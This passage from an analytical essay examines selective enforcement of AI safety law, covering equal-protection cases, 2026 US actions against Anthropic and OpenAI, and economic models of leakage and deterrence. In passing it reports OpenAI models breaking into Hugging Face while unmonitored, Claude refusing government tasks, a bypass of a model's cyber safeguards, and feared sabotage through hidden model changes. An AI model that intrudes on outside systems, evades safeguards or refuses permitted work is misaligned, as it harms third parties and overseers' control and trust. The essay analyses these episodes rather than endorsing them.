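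The result seems harsh on Gallaher, which had acted much like TM Retail except that it had not asked a question. But the opposite ruling would give officials a reason never to correct a mistake in one company's favour, since they might have to do the same for everyone.

### Extending the burden or lifting it

A company that proves unequal treatment still has to persuade the court to remove the company's burden. In *Heckler v. Mathews* (1984), a retired postal worker challenged an exception that let some women receive a full spousal benefit that a man in his position could not. Congress had provided that if a court struck down the exception, nobody would get it, so the government argued that he had nothing to gain. The Supreme Court disagreed, because unequal treatment is an injury in itself, and a court can end it either by extending the benefit or by taking it from the favoured group. The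 justices still upheld the exception as a temporary measure for people who had planned their retirement around the old law. The EU's later deadline for older AI models has a similar purpose.

In *Sessions v. Morales-Santana* (2017), the Supreme Court found it unconstitutional to set different citizenship rules for the children of unmarried mothers and unmarried fathers, but Luis Morales-Santana, who had challenged the difference, gained nothing. He was born abroad to an American father and a foreign mother who were not married at the time. Under the law then in force, an unmarried American father could pass on citizenship only if he had lived in the United States for ten years, at least five of them after the age of 14. An unmarried American mother needed one year. Morales-Santana's father had left 20 days too early to qualify. The Court applied the longer requirement to mothers from then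 on instead of applying the shorter one to fathers.

The Court asked what Congress would have done if it had known the distinction was invalid. Judges usually expect lawmakers to prefer extending a benefit, but the one-year rule was a small exception to a general policy, and extending it would have displaced that policy. The same test would often work against a developer that challenges a safety rule. If a court found that California could not constitutionally exempt some company, it might conclude that the legislature would prefer to end the exemption and keep the rule.

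In *Barr v. American Association of Political Consultants* (2020), political groups challenged a ban on automated calls to mobile phones because Congress had later exempted calls to collect debts owed to the government. They argued that the exemption was unequal and asked the Supreme Court to strike down the whole ban. The Court removed only the exemption, so the ban still applied to the political groups and now covered the debt collectors too.

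American courts sometimes remedy unequal treatment by reducing the burden on the party treated worse, particularly for past payments and punishments. In *Sioux City Bridge Co. v. Dakota County* (1923), a county taxed a company's bridge at its full value and other property at 55 per cent of its value. The company could not realistically sue to raise everyone else's taxes, so the Supreme Court held that it was entitled to a lower assessment, even though state law required all property to be taxed at full value. *Morales-Santana* likewise acknowledged that a defendant convicted under an unconstitutionally unequal law can attack the conviction, even if the legislature could later cure the law by extending it to more people.

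A lower tax bill costs the public only money, so these cases provide more support for reducing a developer's fine than for lifting its safety duties. Courts have less guidance when officials are at fault rather than the law. In *Armstrong*, the Supreme Court noted that it had never decided whether a judge must dismiss charges against a defendant whom prosecutors chose because of race.

### Two developers and one lawsuit

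Suppose firm B now also has $600 million in revenue, so SB 53's duty to publish a safety plan covers both firms. Neither publishes one. In June, California's attorney general sues A for $1 million and does nothing about B. A's model has 50 million users and B's has 2 million. A's chief executive criticised the governor in May.

A might first ask the attorney general to wait until he has sued B. *Moog* does not bind a state official, but a California court could find its reasoning persuasive. A can easily prove that B broke the same rule, since B's website has no plan. But A can't show that a fine of less than 0.2 per cent of its revenue would destroy it, and the attorney general can say that he sued A first because its model reaches more people.

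Next, A claims selective prosecution. B is a good comparator as far as the duty goes, though the attorney general will argue that the difference in users matters. A also has a forbidden ground, because the Constitution protects its chief executive's criticism. But A lacks proof that the criticism motivated the lawsuit. The timing is suspicious, but a lawsuit one month after a speech could be a coincidence, particularly if the investigation began in February. An email telling staff to sue A because of the speech would change the case completely.

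Without the email, A could try a class-of-one claim. The duty to publish is as clear a standard as the 15-foot easement in Olech, but A is challenging the attorney general's choice of whom to sue, and he can't be expected to sue everyone at once. The number of users would probably also count as a rational basis for that choice.

A would have a better case if both firms had published nearly identical plans and the office had formally accepted B's and rejected A's without explaining the difference. A judge following *Bracco* could send both decisions back, but the office might then reject B's plan too.

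If the European Commission had brought the case instead, its leniency towards B would not excuse A, although A could dispute its fine if the Commission calculated it by a method that treated the two firms differently. A British court would ask whether the regulator had a rational explanation for not acting against B, and the difference in their number of users would probably be enough.

If the email existed, the judge would have good grounds to dismiss the $1 million claim. SB 53 would still require A to publish a plan, and if A kept refusing, the attorney general could bring a new case. Preferably, someone who had not seen the speech would decide whether to bring it.

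## The 2026 United States actions against Anthropic and OpenAI

The Trump administration acted against Anthropic twice in 2026. The Pentagon blacklisted the company in March, and the Commerce Department restricted its newest models in June. OpenAI was accused in February of breaking SB 53, and it faced official inquiries after its models broke into Hugging Face in July. Each company could name competitors that seemed to be in much the same position.

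### The export directive

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5, a public version of its Mythos model with extra cybersecurity safeguards. The company had warned about Mythos's hacking abilities and held it back from wide release. A person close to the company said the government had helped test Fable 5 and had approved its release, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times.

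Three days later Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an is-informed letter, which the Commerce Department uses to tell a specific company that it needs an export licence. Anthropic needed a licence before it could give any foreign national access to Mythos or Fable, even one who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if the company disobeyed. Anthropic said it could not block only foreign nationals at such short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone.

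Lutnick relaxed the order on 26 June by exempting Anthropic's foreign employees and certain "trusted partners" from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but he did not ease the restrictions on Fable 5. Wider access returned only after 30 June, so the public had no access to Fable 5 for more than two weeks.

The government gave two reasons for the order. Lutnick wrote that officials feared military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. Lawrence (2026) reported for Fox Business, in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, that a senior official instead blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to concerns about Fable 5. The reasons are compatible, since a company that handles a reported weakness badly is a greater risk. But fixing the weakness should be enough to end an order based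 on danger, while officials can keep one based on distrust in place until they feel satisfied.

Anthropic said officials believed one of Fable 5's safeguards could be bypassed. The company said the reported bypass had exposed only "minor" software flaws that other public models could also find, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had shown the same capability. It argued that applying the government's standard to every developer would halt all new releases. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including some from Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter asking the administration to lift the restrictions.

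Whether OpenAI was similarly situated depends on which capability matters. On Anthropic's account, GPT-5.5 was a good comparator for what the bypass had actually produced. The comparison is harder if the concern is what Fable 5 could do without its safeguards, because Anthropic itself had thought the underlying model too dangerous for general release. Officials could reasonably fear that a method which had so far found small flaws would go on to find serious ones. Settling the question would require running the same tests on both companies' models, with and without safeguards. Without such tests, Anthropic's candour about Mythos probably counted against it.

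The order was meant to prevent misuse, but taking Fable 5 offline does little to stop a foreign intelligence service that can get the same help from GPT-5.5. Anthropic's comparison with rivals was therefore a stronger argument against this order than it would have been against an order to contain a model under test.

### Legal grounds and procedure

Lutnick relied on two powers, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (Mondaq, 2026). The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The department's export regulations also let it require a particular firm to get a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach military intelligence users in certain countries. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used the emerging-technology power before.

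Neither power fits an online AI model well. Customers send requests to Fable 5 over the internet and receive answers, but not a copy of the model. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 the department advised companies that remote access to software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. A bill before Congress would give the department authority over remote access, which suggests the bill's supporters think it lacks that authority now. The rule on military intelligence concerns particular countries, such as China and Russia, but Lutnick's order covered foreigners of every nationality. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

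Mayer Brown accepted that the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials a factual basis for their fears about foreign intelligence services. But it questioned whether export law covers AI models and remote access, and why the order had to apply worldwide.

Anthropic had almost no opportunity to respond before the order took effect, because the administration contacted it the same day Lutnick sent the letter. Afterwards, officials met the company's technical staff nearly every day, and the national cyber director joined talks at the Commerce Department on 15 June.

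An emergency can justify acting first and hearing the company later. This justification is harder to accept if the government had approved the release a few days earlier, as the person close to Anthropic claimed. But officials may have learned something new after that, since according to Mondaq, an unnamed American company alerted senior officials to the bypass shortly before Lutnick acted.

### The request to OpenAI

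On 26 June, the day Lutnick relaxed the order against Anthropic, OpenAI announced a limited release of GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had shown the government what the model could do and, at the government's request, was giving access first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. It called this a "short-term step" and expected to widen access within weeks.

The United States took similar but much milder action against OpenAI two weeks after acting against Anthropic. OpenAI delayed a new product, while Anthropic had to withdraw one that customers were already using. Anthropic also received an order backed by criminal penalties, whereas OpenAI received a request, though it might have found the request difficult to refuse after seeing what happened to Anthropic.

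The episode looks more like hurried, uneven levelling up than simple favouritism towards OpenAI. Officials still had no public rule specifying what would trigger a restriction on either company. An executive order of 2 June had created a voluntary process for companies to work with the government on releasing frontier models, and OpenAI said it hoped to help turn this into a repeatable procedure. Mayer Brown suggested a more formal route, in which the Commerce Department could identify the technical features that worried it and publish a control in a temporary category of its export list. Every developer could then check its model against the same threshold.

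In October, Emil Michael issued a warning to developers who do not "cooperate", which suggests that officials kept the option of singling out a company. Anthropic had particular reason to worry about how he might use that word, because as the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering he had negotiated with the company earlier in the year and then written the memorandum used to justify blacklisting it.

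### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked the company to remove its contractual limits and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of the limits but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough to operate lethal autonomous weapons, and that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance AI would make possible.

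Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026 and gave Anthropic three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, he would either declare it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. The threats were hard to reconcile, because they implied that Anthropic was both a danger to national security and essential to it.

Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic, even on unrelated work. In early March he formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two statutes.

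The statutes led to separate lawsuits. Anthropic challenged one designation, along with the public orders of 27 February, in a federal trial court in California. It challenged the other designation directly in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

### The California judgment

Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California suspended the measures in March and ruled mostly for Anthropic on 27 August in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism.

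Anthropic had to prove three things:

- The Constitution protected its public statements.
- The government's response would discourage an ordinary person from speaking.
- Those statements were a substantial reason for the response.

Most companies would struggle to prove the last point, but in Anthropic's case officials had put much of the evidence in writing. Hegseth's public announcement accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling". Michael wrote in his memorandum that the risk from the company had grown partly because it was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Firm A, in the earlier example of a lawsuit that followed its chief executive's speech, had no document like these.

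The government could still have won by showing that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused the contract terms without speaking publicly, but Lin was not persuaded. The Pentagon had accepted the two limits for years and had given Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. She found no mention of a possible supply-chain risk before the dispute became public. Government lawyers also said the Pentagon feared hidden changes to Claude regardless of its contractual rights. Lin took this as a concession that accepting the terms on 27 February would not have spared Anthropic the measures.

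Lin also examined whether Claude posed a special danger. Michael had warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. But the company gave undisputed evidence that it cannot access a model after delivering it to the Pentagon's systems, and that the Pentagon and its cloud providers test every new version before using it. The government then dropped the claim about interference during operations and argued instead that Anthropic might hide something in a future version.

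Lin pointed out that many other software suppliers could try the same thing. She also noted that the government had conceded Anthropic's technology was no riskier to national security than any other "black box" AI model. The Pentagon's remaining claim was that it could not trust Anthropic.

Anthropic's rivals were therefore like Anthropic in the respect that should have mattered most to a finding about sabotage. Unlike Anthropic, they were willing to accept the Pentagon's terms, which was a good reason to buy from them instead. Lin agreed that the Pentagon could choose its own suppliers, and Amodei had offered to help it switch. But a disagreement over terms hardly explains why a military contractor should be forbidden to use Claude for work unrelated to the military. Government lawyers conceded that Hegseth had no statutory authority for that ban.

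The procedure was also flawed. Anthropic knew that the Pentagon disliked its terms, but it had no chance to contest the claim that it might sabotage military systems, and it saw the reasoning behind that claim only after it sued. Talking to Anthropic first could have corrected the mistake about its access to delivered models. Lin saw no emergency that justified skipping this step, and Hegseth had planned to keep using Claude for up to six months.

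The statute in the California case required Hegseth to consider less intrusive measures and explain to Congress why they would not work. His notices to congressional committees did not discuss them. Pentagon regulations also required the under secretary for intelligence to assess the risk, but Michael did so instead, while he was still negotiating with Anthropic. He dated his memorandum 2 March, one business day after Hegseth announced the outcome. On 4 March he emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to an agreement. Lin concluded that the official reasons appeared to be a pretext.

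More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns about the measures. The company estimated that the measures, if they took full effect, would reduce its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars, which is thousands of times SB 53's maximum penalty for a violation.

Anthropic lost some of its claims. Lin rejected its argument that Trump's order violated the separation of powers, because the company had not shown that he had clearly exceeded his constitutional authority. She also rejected its claim that five agencies, including NASA and the Commerce Department, had imposed unauthorised sanctions, because it was not clear that they had made final decisions. Anthropic lost every claim against four bodies that had taken no part, including the Federal Reserve Board and the Social Security Administration. The judgment therefore leaves open whether a president may sometimes tell agencies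 to avoid a supplier.

Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, defended the Pentagon in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026). He argued that Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty created when a supplier of critical military technology keeps control over its lawful uses. He accepted that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business. His argument is a good reason to buy a different model, but a much weaker justification for the ban on contractors' unrelated dealings with Anthropic.

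### The contrary ruling in Washington

The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result on 25 September, voting two to one to uphold Hegseth's designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had "ample support" for finding a national security risk (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). Judge Neomi Rao agreed, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

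The courts disagreed partly because the statutes are worded differently. The statute in the California case concerned the risk that an adversary might sabotage or otherwise "subvert" a military system. The 2018 law also covers the risk that someone might "otherwise manipulate" it. Anthropic argued that this too required malicious intent, since the phrase follows a list that includes sabotage. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, explains that the majority disagreed and considered it enough that Anthropic trained Claude and could in theory influence it through updates. The court also cited occasions when Claude had refused tasks from government users.

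This reading makes unequal treatment easy to justify. Every developer trains its own models and can change the next version, so nearly all of them could meet the definition, and officials could choose which one to exclude. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer extends the worry beyond AI, asking whether a logistics contractor that refused to send staff into a war zone without protection might also count as a supply-chain risk.

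The courts also disagreed about motive. The D.C. Circuit accepted that the Constitution protected Anthropic's statements and that the designation harmed the company, but it found "no causal connection" between the statements and the designation. It concluded that Hegseth had acted because contract negotiations had failed.

Some evidence supports that view. On 24 February Hegseth had tied his threat to the contract terms and set a deadline for accepting them, which looks like hard bargaining. But Michael listed the company's hostility in the press among the reasons for finding a risk, which is hard to explain if the contract was the only problem. Lin's account of the motive seems more convincing, particularly for the sweeping public orders of 27 February. The D.C. Circuit was reviewing only the narrower designation under the 2018 law, for which the failed negotiations are a more plausible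 explanation.

The majority found that Anthropic had received prompt notice and a fair opportunity to contest its exclusion. It accepted the Pentagon's claim of urgency, noting that war with Iran had begun within days of the dispute. Anthropic replied after the designation but did not change Hegseth's mind. It is harder for a company to persuade an official to reverse a decision he has already announced publicly.

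On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the majority had turned a law aimed at hostile foreign actors into one that could cover every government contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raised no legal question broad enough for the full court (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

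Full courts seldom grant requests for a rehearing. But in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) writes that one is likely in this case, because the court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The request was still pending in late November.

In the California case, the government had appealed Lin's temporary March order, and both sides agreed to suspend that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. Her later judgment does not remove the designation under the 2018 law. Contractors may still have to report where they use Anthropic's products in federal work, and stop using them there if the Pentagon tells them to.

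The litigation barely slowed the Pentagon's move to other suppliers. By the end of July, the Pentagon had completed about two-thirds of the move and was deploying models from OpenAI and Google on classified networks, according to MeriTalk's *Judge Questions Pentagon Evidence Behind Anthropic Supply-Chain Risk Designation*. A victory in the full court could clear Anthropic's name and let it compete for later contracts, but the Pentagon would not have to resume using Claude.

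### Why the designation was not safety enforcement

The dispute behind the designation began because Anthropic wanted tighter limits on its product than its customer did. No safety rule required the company to permit autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, although the government described the designation as a security measure and two appeals judges accepted that description. The designation is therefore not a clear example of a government enforcing AI safety against one developer while sparing the others.

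A neutral safety rule would also have led to a different remedy. If Claude had been prone to hidden sabotage, the Pentagon would have needed better tests for Claude and every similar model. Instead, it excluded only Anthropic and moved its work to other models that it conceded in California were no less risky. The broader ban would have pushed private contractors to switch too.

The case for enforcing safety rules immediately does not support the designation, because the government wanted the firm to remove a restriction that might protect people, including Americans who could become targets of surveillance.

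The designation is still relevant to the June export directive because it shows that parts of the administration had a quarrel with Anthropic before anyone reported the Fable 5 bypass. This doesn't prove that Lutnick acted for the same reasons. His department had a specific report about one model, he relaxed the order after two weeks, and officials soon asked OpenAI for a limited release too. But after March, Anthropic could reasonably ask for more evidence than the government's assurance that the order was about security.

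### The SB 53 allegation against OpenAI

OpenAI's first dispute was over an AI safety law, SB 53. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that the company had violated the law by departing from its own safety framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. The model was the first release that OpenAI had classified as "High" in cyber capability. The Midas Project said that the framework required extra safeguards at that level against a model deceiving its developers or working against them, and that OpenAI had not put them in place.

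OpenAI replied that its framework was ambiguously worded and that it had meant to require those safeguards only when a model with High cyber capability could also work independently for long periods. Fortune reported that month that OpenAI was confident it had complied with the law, because its tests and internal experts indicated that GPT-5.3-Codex could not work that way. The Midas Project doubted that OpenAI's evidence could rule out that ability.

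OpenAI may well have meant what it said, but a framework binds a company only loosely if the company can explain away an ambiguity after releasing a model. OpenAI would have done better to correct the text before the release. The allegation also did not prove that anyone was in danger, since a model can be safe even if its developer skips a promised step.

SB 53 holds each company to its own promises, so a competitor in the same position is unusually hard to find. Suppose Google released a model with the same abilities and safeguards as OpenAI's. If Google's framework gave it more discretion, it might not have broken any promise. OpenAI could complain that the law penalises developers for writing detailed commitments, but it could not say that Google had escaped punishment for the same breach. To show selective enforcement, OpenAI would need a rival that had broken an equally clear promise.

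The California attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation when Fortune asked. Confidentiality protects a company's reputation before anyone has established a breach, but it also prevents outsiders from knowing whether the office has examined other developers' frameworks as closely as OpenAI's.

### Inquiries after the Hugging Face breach

State officials began inquiries into OpenAI after its models broke into Hugging Face in July. Because the incident harmed an outside company, the public interest was stronger than in a dispute about the wording of a framework. But SB 53 did not cover the incident, so officials would need a different legal basis to go beyond inquiries, and their choice of law would affect how fair any action was to OpenAI.

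California could rely on its 2025 memorandum with OpenAI, which the company accepted voluntarily and which binds no other developer. If officials instead used general consumer-protection or computer-misuse law, which also binds Anthropic, Google and Meta, OpenAI would have better grounds to ask why they acted against it first.

Anthropic, Meta and Google have all disclosed incidents. To decide whether these are comparable to OpenAI's, an investigator would need to know whether each company's model entered an outside system, how much damage it did, and how quickly the company noticed and warned the victim. OpenAI has admitted that it was not monitoring the model involved in July, which could justify investigating OpenAI first. A rival whose model caused a similar intrusion under similarly poor supervision should then expect an inquiry too.

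The Federal Trade Commission is investigating the industry instead of one developer. It can ask several companies for the same records, including information that OpenAI could not obtain about its rivals. This makes it easier to compare the companies' conduct before deciding whom to pursue. The commission might still act against only one company, but it would have evidence about the others when it explained why.

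## What unregulated rivals do when one firm is bound

When a government enforces a safety rule against one developer, some of that developer's customers may move to a rival that does not follow the rule, and some of the danger moves with them. This displacement, which economists also call leakage, reduces the public benefit of enforcing the rule against a single firm. But a rival that sees the penalty may take more care to avoid one of its own. This effect, called general deterrence, increases the public benefit.

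When a state enforces a rule against one developer, some of its customers may move to rivals. This is a more serious objection to an under-inclusive rule than to selective enforcement, because a rival that the rule covers still has reason to fear a penalty. If California sues firm A and ignores a competitor that broke the same duty, the competitor may gain some of A's customers, but it also has to worry that the state will sue it next. Firm B, whose revenue is too low for SB 53's penalties, can gain those customers without that worry.

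### Sales in a market with two firms

A textbook model of competition gives a sense of how large displacement might be. The numbers are hypothetical.

Suppose two companies sell the same AI service. The price is P = a − Q, where Q is their combined sales in units and a is the price at which nobody would buy any, so each extra unit lowers the price by $1. Producing a unit costs c, and a − c is $90. Each company chooses its most profitable quantity given what the other sells. That quantity is (90 − the other's sales)/2, so both sell 30 units.

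Now a safety rule costs firm 1 an extra $9 per unit but does not apply to firm 2. Firm 1 cuts its sales to 24, the price rises by $3, and firm 2 expands to 33. Firm 2 gains only 3 of the 6 sales that firm 1 loses, because the other buyers find the service too expensive. Firm 1's profit falls from $900 to $576, while firm 2's rises to $1,089, so firm 1 has a real grievance.

Whether the public is safer depends on the risk per sale. If that risk is 1 for both firms before the rule, total risk is 60. If the rule halves firm 1's risk per sale, the total falls to 45 (24 × 0.5 + 33 × 1).

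Firm 2 may be more dangerous than firm 1 was before the rule. If each of firm 2's sales carries a risk of r, total risk is 30 + 30r before the rule and 12 + 33r afterwards, so the rule increases total risk only if r is greater than 6. A rule that costs the same but cuts firm 1's risk per sale only to 0.9 increases total risk if r is greater than 2.8.

| Situation | Firm 1's sales | Firm 2's sales | Total risk if r = 1 | Total risk rises if r is above |
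|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 30 | 30 | 60 | – |
| Rule costs $9 and cuts firm 1's risk to 0.5 | 24 | 33 | 45 | 6 |
| Rule costs $9 and cuts firm 1's risk to 0.9 | 24 | 33 | 54.6 | 2.8 |
| Order stops firm 1 from selling | 0 | 45 | 45 | 2 |

These limits are lower if customers cannot easily do without the service. If all 6 sales that firm 1 loses went to firm 2, the limits would fall from 6 to 3 and from 2.8 to 1.4. So displacement is most worrying when a rule is expensive, improves safety very little and applies to something that customers will buy from someone anyway.

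In the earlier example of two laboratories, the careless one's yearly risk of a serious escape would have to rise from 2 per cent to nearly 3.5 per cent to cancel out the careful one's improvement. In this market, firm 2's sales grow by 10 per cent under the $9 rule, and by 50 per cent if firm 1 disappears. If risk grows in proportion to sales, neither increase would be large enough to cancel out the improvement.

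The model assumes that risk depends on sales, but the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face came from AI models that were being tested internally. It also treats all customers as equally dangerous. It holds firm 2's conduct fixed, although firm 2 might improve its safeguards to avoid a penalty, or lose an excuse for weakening them if its own policy has a marginal-risk clause. Most importantly, it leaves out the competition among AI companies to build the most powerful system first.

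### A race to be first

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between several teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and it then causes a disaster with a probability of 1 minus its safety level.

Suppose two teams know each other's capability, and each thinks the other's success would be as bad as a disaster. If the leader's capability is 0.4 higher, in the model it lowers its safety to 0.4, because its rival could then draw level only by giving up every precaution. The chance of disaster is then 60 per cent.

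The original model has no law that binds only one team, but the same reasoning applies to such a law. If the law makes the leader keep its safety at 1, the rival can win with a safety level just under 0.6. The leader loses the race, but the chance of disaster falls to about 40 per cent. If the leader were 0.8 ahead, the same law would be a serious mistake. The leader could have won without it at a safety level of 0.8, with a 20 per cent chance of disaster, but under the law the rival would have to cut its safety to just under 0.2 to win, raising the chance of disaster to about 80 per cent.

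A weaker law can also do harm. If the leader is 0.4 ahead and the law demands a safety level of 0.6, the rival again wins, with a safety level just under 0.2. The risk is higher than with no law and twice as high as with the strict law.

Firm A therefore has a stronger argument from the race than from lost sales, but only against rules that would slow it down enough to lose, such as a long halt in a close race. The model also assumes a single finish line, after which the losers no longer matter. So far, developers have repeatedly overtaken one another, and a company that falls behind for six weeks can still release the next leading AI model.

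Armstrong and colleagues found that more teams usually make the race more dangerous. If no team knows its own or anyone else's capability, and cutting corners matters as much as skill, the chance of disaster in their most hostile case is 50 per cent with two teams and 80 per cent with five. They also found that very hostile teams take greater risks when they know each other's capabilities than when each knows only its own. A rule that makes one developer publish detailed capability results could therefore lead its rivals to take greater risks, because they would learn how close they are. Regulators could avoid this by receiving the results in confidence.

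### Measured displacement

Economists have studied displacement most closely in markets where customers can switch easily. Fowlie (2009), in *Incomplete Environmental Regulation, Imperfect Competition, and Emissions Leakage*, simulated a carbon market for California's electricity industry. In the simulation, rules that exempted power stations in other states achieved about a third of the emissions reduction of complete rules, at more than twice the cost per ton.

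Electricity is close to the worst case for a partial rule, because customers cannot tell which power station supplied them and utilities can buy power from out of state. The partial rule in Fowlie's simulation still reduced emissions, so her result is a better argument for extending the rule than for scrapping it.

After the 2008 financial crisis, American regulators tightened the rules for banks. Shadow banks, which lend without taking deposits and so avoid many of those rules, nearly doubled their share of new home loans between 2007 and 2015. *Fintech, regulatory arbitrage, and the rise of shadow banks* (Buchak, Matvos and colleagues, 2018) examined four increases in the burden on traditional banks, including higher capital requirements and a wave of mortgage lawsuits. It compared places where local banks were more exposed to these changes with places where they were less exposed. Banks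 shrank more where the burden was heavier, and shadow banks partly filled the gap.

Technology also helped the shadow banks, since some had built convenient online services. Buchak and colleagues used a model of the market to separate the causes, and attributed roughly 60 per cent of the growth to regulation and 30 per cent to technology. An AI developer that blames a safety rule for its lost customers would similarly need to separate the rule's effect from other causes, since the customers may have left because the rival's product was better.

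Chicago Booth's *What's Driving the Growth in 'Shadow Banking'* reports that the new online lenders relied almost entirely on support from Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-sponsored companies that back much of the mortgage market. Officials could therefore have influenced lenders they did not supervise as banks by changing which loans Fannie and Freddie would accept. A government might similarly influence an AI developer outside its safety law through the chips or cloud computing the developer needs, though it would need legal authority to attach safety conditions to them.

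### Weak duties in a supply chain

A rule can also shift safety work between a company and its supplier. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, modelled a company that builds a general-purpose AI system and a specialist that adapts it, perhaps for hospitals. The general developer invests in safety first, the specialist adds more, and they share the revenue from the finished product. In this model, a weak safety requirement that applies only to the specialist can make the product less safe.

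A simple version of their model shows why. Suppose each unit of safety brings in $4 of revenue, which the two companies split equally under a fixed agreement. Each company's cost, in dollars, is the square of the number of units it adds. Without regulation, each company adds 1 unit, so the product has a safety level of 2 and each makes a profit of $3.

A new law then requires the specialist to deliver a product with a safety level of at least 1.8. The product's safety is already 2, but the law reduces it to 1.8, because the general developer can now add nothing to safety and leave the specialist to bring the product up to the legal minimum. The general developer gives up 40 cents of revenue and saves $1 of costs. The specialist's profit falls to 36 cents, but it complies because that is still better than leaving the market.

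In a more elaborate example with one general developer and three specialists, Laufer and colleagues found that regulating only the specialists reduced safety in two of the three areas of use, while regulating only the general developer raised it slightly in all three. Regulating both at suitable levels kept that improvement, made the least safe product safer and prevented the drop in safety that came from regulating only the specialists.

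These companies are partners, so we can't infer from the result what firm B will do when California binds firm A. But the result does matter for choosing whom to bind first. In this example, it is safer to start with the developers of the underlying models, to whom SB 53 and the other frontier laws apply. A state that regulated only the hospitals and banks that use AI might give the developers a reason to do less.

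### Fines at paper mills

The evidence for general deterrence comes mainly from studies of pollution and workplace safety. *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance* (Shimshack and Ward, 2005) covers water pollution from 217 large American pulp and paper mills between 1988 and 1996. Twenty-three regulators, most of them state agencies, oversaw the mills, which reported their pollution every month. Regulators imposed fines for few of the violations they knew about, and only eight of the 23 imposed any for the types of pollution in the study.

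Shimshack and Ward estimated how likely each mill was to break its limit in a given month, based on factors such as its size, past emissions and earlier inspections. They then compared the estimates with and without each fine. One additional fine reduced the chance of a violation across the regulator's whole territory by about 64 per cent in the following year and 27 per cent in the year after. The first-year reduction ranged from 31 to 75 per cent across states.

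In an average month, only a little over 2 per cent of the mills were breaking a limit, so a 64 per cent reduction would bring that below 1 per cent.

The other mills responded almost as strongly as the one that paid the fine. Shimshack and Ward attribute this to the regulator's reputation. A mill doesn't know how tough its regulator is, so it learns from what happens to its neighbours. This is a strong argument for van den Haag against his critics, because even when a regulator can punish only one offender, the public may get most of the benefit from how the others behave.

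Formal orders and notices that carried no fine had no detectable effect on compliance, and an extra inspection achieved much less than an extra fine. Making a fine 10 per cent larger reduced violations by only about 1 per cent. If AI companies behave like paper mills, even a modest fine on firm A could change how other firms behave, but a warning without a fine will not change much.

### Both effects at once

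Evans, Gilpatric and Shimshack (2017) later measured displacement and deterrence together in *Enforcement Spillovers*, a study of 489 large American factories in industries including paper, chemicals, oil refining and steel. They used monthly pollution reports from 1998 to 2006 and fines from 1996 onwards. During that time, regulators imposed 144 fines on 86 of the factories, with a median fine of $11,500.

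State agencies do most of the enforcement of federal water pollution law, so two competing factories can have different regulators. Evans and colleagues found that the effect of a fine depended on which side of the state line a factory was on:

- Other factories in the same industry and state polluted less, so deterrence outweighed any incentive to take over the fined factory's business.
- Factories in other industries in the same state also polluted less. They did not compete with the fined factory, but they had the same regulator.
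- Factories in the same industry in nearby states polluted more. They had no reason to fear the regulator that imposed the fine, and they could expand if their competitor produced less.

By a rough calculation, increased pollution in neighbouring states offset as much as 70 per cent of the reduction at other factories in the fined factory's state. Even then, fines reduced pollution overall, without counting the improvement at the fined factory itself.

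The factories across the line had pollution permits too, but the average factory in the study discharged only about 26 per cent of what its permit allowed, so it could pollute more without breaking any rule. Similarly, if the law lets each AI developer write its own safety framework, a rival with an undemanding framework could take on more customers and more risk while complying fully.

Evans and colleagues also simulated a market of ten equally dirty plants in which tougher enforcement against one did not deter the others. The nine competitors' extra pollution cancelled almost all of the reduction at the first plant, because the plants sold the same product and the enforcement did not cut any plant's pollution per unit of output by much more than it cut production. Industry pollution fell far more when the other plants under the same regulator took the enforcement as a warning.

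Even then the overall gain was modest, because the plants under another regulator still expanded. Each competitor grew only a little, but there were several of them.

### What managers notice

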